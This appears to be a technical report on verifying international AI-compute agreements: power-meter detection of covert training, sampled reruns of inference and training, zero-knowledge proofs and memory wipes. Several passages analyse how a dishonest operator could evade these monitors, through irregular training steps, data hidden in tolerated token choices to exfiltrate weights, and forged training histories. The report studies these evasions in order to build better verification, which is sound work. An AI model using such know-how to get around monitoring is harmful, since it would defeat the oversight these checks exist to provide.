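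The detector has to follow a rhythm that changes speed, because an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow a real run. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second slices. In each slice it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at different frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path through the slices with the highest score:

score = (total prominence along the path − penalties for changing frequency) ÷ number of slices.

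Prominence is the logarithm of the fluctuation's strength at the chosen frequency relative to the median for that slice. A training rhythm scores well because it stands out in slice after slice and drifts slowly. Random fluctuations may stand out in one slice, but the path would have to jump to another frequency in the next slice, and the penalty for jumping would lower its score.

With its threshold set to flag 1 percent of honest windows, the detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of those that drifted moderately.

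The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If it averages over a full second, each reading covers a whole cycle of high and low power, which smooths out the variation, and detection falls to 32 percent. Many ordinary energy meters would therefore be unsuitable, even if they measured total energy accurately.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. The detector still caught at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise was making the training steps irregular, which hid 73 percent of windows in its strongest form. It did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation. In a trial with a small language model, the prover needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, a run planned for 100 days on 2,000 chips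 would need 193 days, or nearly twice as many chips. Nobody has measured whether the increase is as large for frontier models.

### False alarms and evidence over a day

A 1 percent false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows. One honest site would therefore produce

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day,

or more than 1,000 a year. A hundred honest sites would produce nearly 300 a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labels 30-second windows, so if its errors were spread evenly, its 3.06 percent rate would mean 88 false alarms a day for a single chip.

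The verifier can reduce this problem by counting flagged windows over a whole day. If false alarms are independent, an honest site will have ten or more flagged windows on fewer than one day in a thousand. A hidden run that triggers the detector in 10 percent of windows would produce about 29, so the daily count would expose it. A run that triggers it in 2 percent of windows would produce about six, a count that an honest site would reach on roughly 7 percent of days.

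Kimpson and colleagues use a refinement of this idea that lets the verifier raise an alarm at any point in the day. For each window, they calculate p, the share of 5,000 honest windows that score at least as high. They then convert p into a factor, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiply the factors together as the windows come in. The verifier raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000.

| Share of honest windows scoring at least as high (p) | Factor |
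|---|---|
| 0.02% | 35 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

Two extremely suspicious windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm, since they multiply the product by 35 × 35, which is more than 1,000. But a single window at the 1 percent level multiplies the product only by 5, and about five ordinary windows cancel that out. For an honest site the factors average 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 times its starting value is at most one in 1,000.

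This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. Against the strongest disguise, it caught 44 percent of runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Within six hours, it caught every run that used a weaker form of the same disguise.

The verifier would have to restart the test regularly, because after a day of honest work the product is close to zero, and training that began the next morning would take a long time to raise it again. With daily restarts, each site would have about one false alarm every 1,000 days, instead of three a day.

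Watching for longer would not catch most of the 13 percent of runs that escaped detection, because the evidence did not grow on average in 25 of the 200 simulated runs. The simulation also assigned each run's rhythm at random, and the runs that escaped had rhythms within a particular range. A prover who knew this could choose a rhythm in that range, and its chance of being caught would be well below 87 percent. The verifier should therefore judge whether the meter deters cheating by the detection rate for the rhythm that is hardest to detect.

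Pooling also cannot correct a systematic error. If harmless equipment switches on and off about once a second, it affects every window, and more data will only make the verifier more confident in a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that did not involve training, including a power controller, a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests arriving in regular bursts. Each of three detection rules labelled all five as training in at least 97 percent of recordings.

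An alarm therefore shows that something with the rhythm of training is running, and inspectors have to find out what it is. They would also have to investigate alarms from Kimpson's current monitor, which responds to any undeclared work and was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI computing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. To identify recurring causes, the verifier could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as physicists do for gravitational-wave detectors.

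### How much computing a power meter can miss

Some agreements would allow small training runs and ban large ones, so the verifier also needs to know how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that total energy sets only a loose limit on that amount, because the energy needed for one operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format explained most of the difference, and within a given format the values of the data nearly doubled the energy used.

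The verifier cannot object as long as the total is no higher than honest work might have used. If the declared work actually used less, the prover can spend the difference on hidden work. This limits the hidden operations to

[(r_high − r_low) × D + E] ÷ r_hidden.

Here D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each one might need, E is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses on things other than computing, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could need. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

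The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity. Even if the verifier knows the number format, its uncertainty about the declared work's power draw is then about 143 watts, and the rest of the chip's power adds 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts could power about 360 trillion hidden operations a second. Dividing that by the chip's capacity in the declared format, 312 trillion operations a second, gives the ratio of 1.16 mentioned earlier. If the hidden work must use the same format as the declared work, as frontier training probably would, the worst-case ratio falls to 0.66.

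These are upper limits, and a real prover may not be able to reach them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore constructed a run that contained hidden work and matched the total energy of an honest run. The hidden work used 41% of the chip's capacity, and the run passed the energy check. If the same were possible on every chip at the example site, the prover could hide the work of 41,000 chips. The paper gives no limit for many chips together, but the single-chip result is large enough that a verifier should not rely on total energy alone.

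Power readings are therefore better evidence of what kind of work is running than of how much. If the verifier found a power pattern typical of training at a site where small runs were legal, it would need other evidence of the run's size.

### What each study takes for granted

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different workloads and disguises. Each study also relies on an assumption that its experiment did not test.

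| Study | Measurement | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Software readings on one to eight real chips | The prover's machines report the true readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one real chip | Nobody interferes with the probe, and the site's work resembles the recordings |
| Kimpson | Current into one real chip | Nobody interferes with the probe, and the reference covers all declared work and no training |
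| Kimpson and colleagues, on detecting training | Simulated power of a site | The simulated site resembles a real one |
| Kimpson and colleagues, on hidden computing | Energy used by single real chips | The meter is accurate, and the declared work really ran |

Telemetry requires the most trust in the prover because software on the prover's own machines reads and sends the values. A dishonest operator could replay readings from an earlier, permitted workload, and improving the classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if the chip protects its readings from tampering, signs them before sending them, and starts only with approved monitoring software. The verifier would have to test those protections separately, using the methods in the previous section.

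An outside probe does not depend on the prover's software, so the prover can change its readings only by changing the work or the power supply. But a probe gives the verifier only one kind of measurement, and someone has to install and guard it. The energy study argues for an outside meter, but its measurements come from the chips' own counters, so its results don't include the errors an actual meter would add.

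Using telemetry and external power measurements together may be better than choosing one. Rahman and Tajdari compared software power readings with a plug-in meter during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary work, the two agreed well after accounting for the power used by the rest of the machine. Some disguises made the main processor work hard, which added 180 to 230 watts at the wall that the graphics chip's telemetry did not show. If a verifier used both measurements, a prover would have to hide training from two instruments at once, and forged telemetry would have to match the building's actual power use.

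### From single chips to a full site

The most important missing evidence is recordings from many chips working together, taken at the same time inside the chips and at outside meters. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but did not have the equipment. The study could begin with a single rack and a few planted training runs, then move to larger groups of servers. At each stage, testers should check whether the rhythm at the outside meter is as strong as the simulation predicts.

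Real sites are more complicated than the simulated one. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The power supplies in its racks consistently overstate power use, so engineers correct the readings with sensors on the panels that feed several racks. The mix of equipment varies across the site, and the power used for cooling changes with the weather. A verifier would need to set its alarm thresholds using honest recordings from the site itself.

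The position of the meters determines how small a run they can detect. At the example site, a run on 2,000 chips would draw about 2.5 MW, or 2 percent of the total. The simulation tested no training run that used less than 20 percent of the AI power, so its results do not show that a single meter on the main supply would detect a run this small. Meta's main switchboards each carry about 3 MW. If the prover put all 2,000 chips on one switchboard, they could be the dominant load measured by a meter there.

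The example site would need about 42 switchboards of that size. Their meters would produce around 120 false alarms a day with unpooled five-minute windows, but only about one every 24 days with the pooled test and a daily restart. The prover could still spread its run across all 42 switchboards, so testers should also test whether the verifier can detect a weak rhythm by combining readings from several meters.

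Equipment that smooths the power supply is a further obstacle, and a site may have it for legitimate reasons. Rapid power swings can damage transformers and generators, so engineers are developing batteries and similar storage to absorb them. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10 kW prototype built from parts costing $3,500. For a site with 100,000 AI chips in 12,500 servers, the parts would cost about $44 million, a small sum for a site of that size. The prototype works with any training workload and requires no software changes.

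A meter on the grid side of energy storage that smooths a site's power draw might register little or no training rhythm. The verifier could instead measure the power between the storage and the chips, or the flow in and out of the storage, which has to follow the rhythm to cancel it. If the storage is inside the racks, the meters have to be there too, and the verifier loses much of the convenience of monitoring a whole site from outside. Testers should therefore repeat any successful trial with the smoothing equipment switched on.

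Testers would need about 3,000 days of recordings from honest operators, with no false alarms, to show with 95 percent confidence that a pooled test raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 1,000, by the 3/n rule given earlier. Thirty sites could provide these in 100 days. The recordings should include busy and quiet periods, repairs, software updates and new models, since an honest operator will have all of these.

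Testers could measure detection at the same sites by planting training runs there. A red team that knows how the detector works should choose how to disguise the runs, how many chips to use and where, and should adapt after each attempt. None of the five studies tested this on more than eight chips. The testers should shrink the planted runs until the detector begins to miss them, because an agreement can use the meters to enforce a limit on training only if the limit is above that size.

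## Testing declared workloads by recomputing samples

The verifier can test a record by rerunning the declared workload on a controlled machine and checking whether the output matches the recorded one. At the example site, matching reruns would support the claim that the chips answered customers' prompts with the model named in the records. Power and telemetry readings can suggest that a chip is training a model, but they cannot confirm that a particular record is true.

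### From network traffic to a rerun

The procedure is the one in Cankaya's reference architecture. Taps send the verifier fingerprints of all traffic, the prover keeps the readable data, and a controlled machine reruns samples that the verifier picks later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* works out the details for a site of 100,000 chips, the same size as the example site. Each fingerprint covers a group of packets, for instance 150, so the prover needs an index of what each group contains. If one answer fills 120 packets and the next fills 70, the first fingerprint covers the first answer and 30 packets of the second. To test that fingerprint, the machine reruns both prompts, rebuilds the 150 packets and checks whether they give the same fingerprint.

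The verifier draws the sample from its own list of fingerprints, so the prover cannot exempt a false record from sampling by leaving it out of the declaration.

Storage is a large part of the cost. If every chip produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second and each token travels in its own packet of about 200 bytes, the prover has to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. By the paper's estimate, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a site. Sending several tokens per packet would greatly reduce the storage needed. For taps at the edge of a site, Cankaya estimates an upfront cost of less than 0.01 percent.

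Grouping packets also protects the prover's secrets, because a fingerprint hides a record only if nobody can guess the record. With one token per packet and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the verifier could fingerprint every possible packet and read the answers by matching the prover's fingerprints against that list. A fingerprint that covers 100 packets leaves far too many possibilities to try.

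The procedure relies on four assumptions:

- The record is complete, so the servers did no work that left no trace in it.
- Honest records match when the machine reruns them.
- False records do not match.
- The verifier can tell whether the program that ran was training or inference.

The machine also has to run the checking code correctly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests keeping that code simple, running it on trusted hardware even if this is slow, and using several servers run by independent teams.

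Testers can check part of the first assumption by deleting or relabelling some stored records and confirming that the audit fails. But taps at the edge of a site record only what enters and leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* argues that after enough successful reruns, the prover would have had no spare capacity for hidden work. That is true only if declared work keeps the chips almost fully occupied. If declared work used 60 percent of the example site's capacity, the prover could do 40,000 chips' worth of unrecorded work, as long as the results stayed inside the site or left without crossing a tap.

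### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

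An AI chip splits long sums into parts and calculates them in parallel. The split affects how the result is rounded, and it depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip is processing together. A tiny difference in rounding can occasionally make the model choose a different token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the same software gave 80 different answers, although the model was set to always choose the most likely token.

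A verifier can respond by accepting reruns that are close enough, or by recreating the original conditions so precisely that every bit matches.

### Accepting close matches

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its text. For every 32 tokens, the prover saves a compressed 258-byte record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. The verifier recalculates these values and accepts the record if the differences stay below set thresholds.

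The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. In 2,000 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, recalculated values matched the originals' order of magnitude (binary exponent) for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096. The method detected every change of model, prompt or number format that Ong and colleagues tried, and raised no false alarms across several chip types and software settings.

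Those results are weaker evidence than they seem. Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in the same experiments, so finding no false alarms there was not an independent test of the thresholds. The hardware comparison used 400 prompts. By the 3/n rule, even zero false mismatches in 400 prompts would be consistent with a false-mismatch rate of up to 0.75 percent. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 honest records would produce about 22 false mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues also report that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds misses small changes such as quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits).

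A check on internal values shows that the declared model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A prover could write any text, run it through the declared model and save the resulting values, which would pass the check.

Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by checking how the software chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the prover and the verifier generate the random numbers from the same seed, only rounding can make their choices differ. For each token, the verifier calculates

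difference = highest total − total of the token in the record.

The difference is zero if the choices agree. The verifier averages the difference over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A version that compares compressed internal values needed only two tokens.

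Differences between chips can still hide a small change. For one 30-billion-parameter model, honest results came from both A100 and H200 chips, which widened the range of normal differences and made it harder to detect a slight change in how randomly the model chose tokens. The method worked much better when the prover and verifier both used H200s.

The main advantage of close matching is speed. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but a verifier that already has the answer can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that ran on computers the organisers did not control and used TOPLOC to check answers. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it.

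But a prover can exploit the tolerance. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much an attacker must alter a model's internal values to change its output. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in AI, many of these alterations were no larger than ordinary rounding differences, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. A 32-bit format reduced the rounding differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, leaving a clear margin between them and the attacker's alterations.

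A prover can also hide messages in the choices that the tolerance allows. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that even with shared seeds, each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data. At the example site, which could produce 200 million tokens a second, that adds up to 20 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under five days.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya's tests in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* showed that exact reruns were possible with ordinary software and no special settings, if the rerun used the same chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips. Different physical chips of the same model gave identical results. Changing the contents of the other requests in a batch did not affect the results either.

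The exceptions came from routines that let parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these in some software for models with weights stored as small integers. One of these models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, was the only one Cankaya could not reproduce. Another became reproducible when Cankaya switched routines.

For each rerun, the prover therefore has to record the hardware model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips, and the batch size at every step. The batch size is the only item that changes constantly, and recording it adds one number per step to the log.

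Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier does not need the prover's chips. In tests of blocks from a 4-billion-parameter model, the program reproduced every intermediate value on four chip models, including 71 million values in one block on an A100. It failed for some short inputs on the H100, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine. With 100 tokens, 37.9 percent of the values in one calculation were wrong. In these comparisons, the model processed whole passages at once, as it does when reading a prompt, so testers should repeat them for text that the model generates token by token.

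Exactness matters most for detecting extra work. A prover could hide unreported requests in a batch of declared ones. Cankaya measured, as a ratio, how clearly such changes to a batch show up when the verifier reruns A100 work on an H100 without imitating the A100's rounding. A ratio near 1 means the change cannot be distinguished from the differences between the chips.

| What the prover misreports | Size of the change relative to hardware differences |
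|---|---|
| Format of 4-bit weights | 26.7 |
| Software for the attention calculation | 10.5 |
| Batch size | 1.08 |
| Number of chips sharing the work | 0.90 |

An exact rerun can sometimes detect a false batch size. But when the model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the results, so a rerun would miss extra requests. Testers should therefore plant unreported requests in batches with both short and long prompts.

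Some developers are removing these differences. DeepSeek has published routines whose results do not depend on batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed, while an earlier set from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20 percent. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) goes further by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, so every machine produces identical bits. Removing the differences makes honest reruns easier to match but also removes the evidence of batch size and hardware. A verifier that wants to detect extra requests may therefore prefer software whose results change with batch size.

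Checking a sample exactly takes a manageable amount of compute. Cankaya assumes 3,200 requests averaging 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Rerunning them within a day would take about 3 high-end processors, or 30 if imitating the original chips' rounding takes ten times as much compute. The most demanding case, with 32,000 requests averaging 100,000 tokens, would take about 275 processors, or 2,750 with the same tenfold increase.

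In the estimate, the 3,200 requests come from 50 batches of 64, a sample that could easily miss the false requests if the prover falsifies whole batches. If one batch in 1,000 is false, 50 random batches have only a 5 percent chance of including a false one. The verifier should instead take one request from each of 3,200 batches, which raises the chance to 96 percent. This should take little more computation, since the contents of the other requests in a batch do not affect the sampled request's result.

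### False mismatches in an audit

If one workload in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random samples have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But suppose an honest rerun fails once in 10,000 times because of a hardware fault or a missing detail in the log. The chance of at least one false mismatch in the same audit is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 26 percent.

If the verifier treated any mismatch as a violation, it would wrongly accuse an honest prover in about one audit out of four.

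| Honest reruns that fail | Chance of a false mismatch in 3,000 samples | Clean reruns needed to show that the rate is this low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 |

Requiring two mismatches before raising an alarm would reduce the chance of wrongly accusing an honest prover from 26 to about 4 percent, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a prover with one false workload in 1,000 from 95 to about 80 percent. Increasing the sample to 4,750 would bring the chance of catching that prover back to 95 percent, but would raise the chance of wrongly accusing an honest one to 8 percent.

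Repeating the failed rerun on another machine is better. If a fault in the verifier's equipment caused the first failure, the second rerun should match. But if a fault corrupted the prover's original computation, the record is wrong and no rerun will match it. Testers therefore need to measure the failure rate on hardware like the prover's, under normal load and over a long period.

The published tests are too small to show that the failure rate is very low. Cankaya's comparison of chip types includes ten identical runs on each of seven Nvidia products. Seventy runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 percent. Cankaya's explanation of what causes the differences is a good reason to expect a much lower rate, but it does not cover rare hardware faults or mistakes in the logs.

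The same trial can measure how well reruns expose false records. Testers should plant several kinds, such as answers from a different model, altered weights, wrong batch sizes, and training logged as customer traffic. They should report the detection rate for each kind.

### Replaying training

Training is harder to rerun than inference because each step depends on the one before. To replay step 51, the verifier needs the weights from the end of step 50, the training data, the random-number settings and the running averages used to adjust the weights. Training software is also more likely than inference software to add numbers in an unpredictable order, although there are alternatives whose results repeat exactly.

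*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested exact replay for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a small amount of further training. The fine-tuning method was LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The prover saves the full training state every few steps and commits to all its records before the auditor chooses which steps to replay.

The main trial used a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for 100 steps, with three planted violations: a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of how much the weights changed at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted seven, then rejected step 35 and stopped, so the random audit never reached the skipped update. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 rejected both.

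Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every replay matched exactly. The rate at which an honest prover's work fails to match could still be as high as 0.14 percent, or about four false mismatches in 3,000 samples. The auditor needs the same type of chip and software as the prover. It also sees the model's weights and training data, so a rival government could use this method only inside something like the sealed room in Cankaya's design.

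The software settings that make replay exact and the record keeping together slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 percent, depending on the length of the training texts. They slow the prover's training throughout, however few steps the auditor checks. The audit took about 145 seconds for a run that had taken 363 seconds, because the auditor had to replay 34 steps to check eight.

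Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the work of auditing by checking suspicious steps more often. They identified these steps from the prover's own reports of the error and the size of each update. They then calculated how many steps the auditor would have to select for a 90 percent chance of including a violation, and timed audits of that size.

| Planted violation | Steps checked, random choice | Steps checked, suspicious steps favored | Change in audit time |
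|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The savings depend on the violations looking unusual, and Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of the planted violations. A covert adversary would choose violations that look ordinary or disguise violations by reporting false values. Plain random sampling is therefore the safer basis for verifying a treaty.

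Jin and colleagues keep the model private by replaying its training inside a protected area of a processor at the prover's site. That area is too small for a whole large model, so they divide training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps, and check a random sample of blocks. The method slowed fine-tuning of two language models by 11 to 36 percent. It also required 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, which would be a heavy burden in a frontier training run.

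The calculated chance of detecting a violation depends on how many blocks it affects. If the prover skips a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 percent of blocks has an 87 percent chance of exposing it. But if the prover tampers with the weights in only one block, checking half of all blocks has only a 50 percent chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works much better against large-scale false reporting than against a single small change, such as one that plants a hidden behaviour in the model.

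Jin and colleagues accept small rounding differences. They found that tampering with the weights required far larger changes, so tolerance was less of a problem for training than for inference. According to *OVIG* (2026), checks based only on the distance between two sets of weights become easier to exploit as the replayed stretch gets longer. *OVIG* instead compares the gradients, the adjustments calculated at each step, while allowing for differences between chips.

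Even an exact replay shows only that the record is consistent. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover could build a false training history that reproduces correctly, for example by joining parts of different runs. They suggest extra requirements, such as a provably random order for the training data, a limit on the compute available for forging histories, and a declared training history for every model in large-scale use. Testers should have a red team try to forge a history that passes the replay, and measure how much compute the forgery takes.

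### Telling training from inference

A perfect match shows that the declared program produced the declared output. The verifier still has to decide whether that program was inference. Rice's theorem rules out any method that could decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. A prover could exploit this by writing training code that looks like an unusual kind of inference.

The practical solution is to allow only approved programs. The prover submits its inference software and model weights in advance, reviewers examine the software, and the controlled machine reruns samples using only the approved versions. The verifier then has to recognise a short list of programs instead of classifying any program someone might write. Reviewers would have to approve every update to the software, which developers change often. A red team could test the review by submitting both honest updates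 and updates that conceal training, then counting how many of each the reviewers approve.

Correctly identifying inference may still not prevent training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and then learns from the attempts that scored well. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that has 95 percent of its computing under verification and uses it to generate attempts, then secretly trains on them with the other 5 percent. Every attempt by an approved model would pass a rerun. The verifier would have to stop the attempts from reaching the hidden chips, or stop the improved model from returning to the verified ones.

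Small gaps in recomputation matter because they leave room for hidden messages. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, any one of which might slow training substantially, and one of them is recomputation that reduces the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 percent. The estimate of 0.1 bits per token is about 0.5 percent of the most that a token could carry, so close matching still leaves about 50 times the capacity that this threshold allows. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three thresholds.

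### Limiting each piece of work

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose a test that does not require the verifier to read the program. The prover commits to a fixed set of model weights and code, then divides all the site's work into separate pieces. Each piece must satisfy three limits:

- its input is smaller than a set size,
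- its output is smaller than a set size,
- it uses no more than a set amount of computing.

A controlled rerun must reproduce each sampled output from the fixed starting point and that piece's input alone.

Inference fits easily within these limits because a million-token prompt is only about 2 megabytes and the answer does not depend on what the server did for other customers. A large training run exceeds the limits because reproducing a model trained on a trillion tokens from the fixed starting point would require a piece with all trillion tokens as its input. That is a million times as much data as the long prompt, and processing it would take vastly more computing.

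If the prover treated each training step as a separate piece, the weights left by the previous step would have to count as input, because they are not part of the fixed starting point. For a model with more than a trillion parameters, the weights and running averages come to roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the long prompt. Compression would have to narrow this gap enormously for a step to fit. Fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights might fit more easily, so the proposal is better suited to ruling out frontier training than to ruling out all training.

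The argument is promising because it relies on large differences in size rather than on recognising particular software, but it still needs two kinds of test. Operators would apply the limits to real customer traffic, including long documents, video and AI agents that work for hours, and record how many legitimate requests exceed them. A red team would try to train a model within the limits by compressing its updates, splitting them into many pieces or disguising them as prompts. Together, the tests would produce a curve showing how much each limit slows training and how much legitimate work it blocks.

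Testers should also plant pieces of the workload that secretly use data that earlier work left in a server's memory. The controlled machine starts without that data, so it should fail to reproduce their outputs. If it reproduces any of them, the limits on input do not hold.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea but avoids recomputation. It proposes dividing the chips into small groups, limiting the traffic to each group and sending requests to groups at random, so that the prover cannot easily coordinate training between groups. This is simpler to operate, but the verifier no longer checks whether the outputs are what the declared model would produce.

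### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover show that a committed model produced an output from a committed input without revealing the model. The prover's computer turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a short proof that it has a solution to all of them. If the claimed result is false, the prover has practically no way to produce a proof that passes. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, so the check doesn't need a machine that both sides trust and that has access to the prover's secrets.

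The obstacle is how long the proofs take to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Each pass generates one token, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days. In informal experiments on tiny models in 2026, producing a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation.

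Sampling may make even this overhead manageable. Suppose the example site sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing capacity for proofs. With a millionfold overhead, it could prove one token in a billion. The site produces about 17 trillion tokens a day, so the verifier could demand around 17,000 proofs a day. A prover that falsified a billion tokens, about five seconds of the site's output, would be caught once on average.

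The objection is that a token depends on everything before it in the conversation. If a proof has to cover 10,000 earlier tokens, it takes up to 10,000 times as much computation. At worst, the site could then prove fewer than two tokens a day, and a prover could falsify about 14 hours of output before it could expect to be caught.

The prover could avoid repeating that work by committing to the intermediate results the model stores for each earlier token. Each proof would then cover only one new step, and the computation needed would return to its original level. But the committed results for one step of a large model take up around 30 kilobytes, compared with a few bytes for a token, and the prover could hide data in all of them by faking the step. A billion false steps could hold 30 terabytes, enough for many copies of a trillion-parameter model.

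Sampling therefore makes it plausible that a verifier could tolerate a millionfold overhead when showing that nearly all of the declared work was genuine. The case is weaker if the verifier must also keep hidden communication very small. The dispute depends partly on measurements nobody has made at a realistic scale, and the overhead on frontier models may differ from the overhead on tiny ones. A useful experiment would generate proofs for randomly chosen tokens from a large model, in conversations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and report the time, the memory and the amount of data each false step could hide.

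Testers would also need to attack the proof software. If programmers leave out one of the equations, a false calculation can produce a valid proof. Such errors have occurred in other zero-knowledge systems, and planting false calculations would expose some of them.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) disputes the common view that zero-knowledge proofs of training are impractical at frontier scale. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup to reruns in a sealed room, in case they mature enough to become the better choice.

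## Testing the limits on hidden memory and communication

Reruns check the work the prover recorded, but the same machines may also have done other work. A server at the example site could answer every customer correctly and use its spare capacity to train a hidden model. The server would need memory for the model and a way to exchange results with other servers. The verifier can restrict both by wiping the memory from time to time and limiting the data that goes in and out. It can also estimate how much capacity the declared work leaves unused.

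### How a memory wipe works

The prover controls the machine, so its report that the memory is empty proves nothing. A proof of secure erasure instead makes the prover fill the memory with new data, which leaves no room for the old:

1. The verifier sends the prover a short random number.
2. From this number, the prover calculates a value for every location in memory and writes it there, over whatever the memory held before. Each value is a hash (a fixed-length number calculated from other data) of several earlier values, so nobody can calculate it without calculating those first.
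3. The verifier asks for the values at random locations. The prover passes only if every answer is correct and arrives within a time limit that is too short for recalculating a missing value.

The verifier could also send all the random data itself, but according to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, this would take two to three hours for the 500 TB in a rack.

If the prover holds back a fraction f of the memory, it cannot store about that fraction of the values, so it passes r challenges with a probability of about (1 − f)^r. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that f must be below roughly 0.005 percent, so that a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each cannot hold a hidden model of 1 GB. By this formula, 60,000 challenges have a 95 percent chance of exposing a prover that holds back that much. At one challenge per millisecond, they would take a minute.

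*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents the version that Amodo used. It was designed to remove malware from small internet-connected devices. Most earlier software-only methods assumed that the device had no outside help during the wipe. The paper proves its method secure under the weaker assumption that any outside helper is too slow to answer within the time limit. The program that performs the wipe still needs a little memory for itself.

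Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven of these protocols on three small devices, the largest with 440 KB of memory. All were feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds, and none was best in every setting. In one example, 71 challenges show that a device has erased 90 percent of 8 KB, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that a cheating device passes. That may be enough to remove malware, but the remaining tenth of an AI server's memory could hold a large model.

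### The Amodo trials

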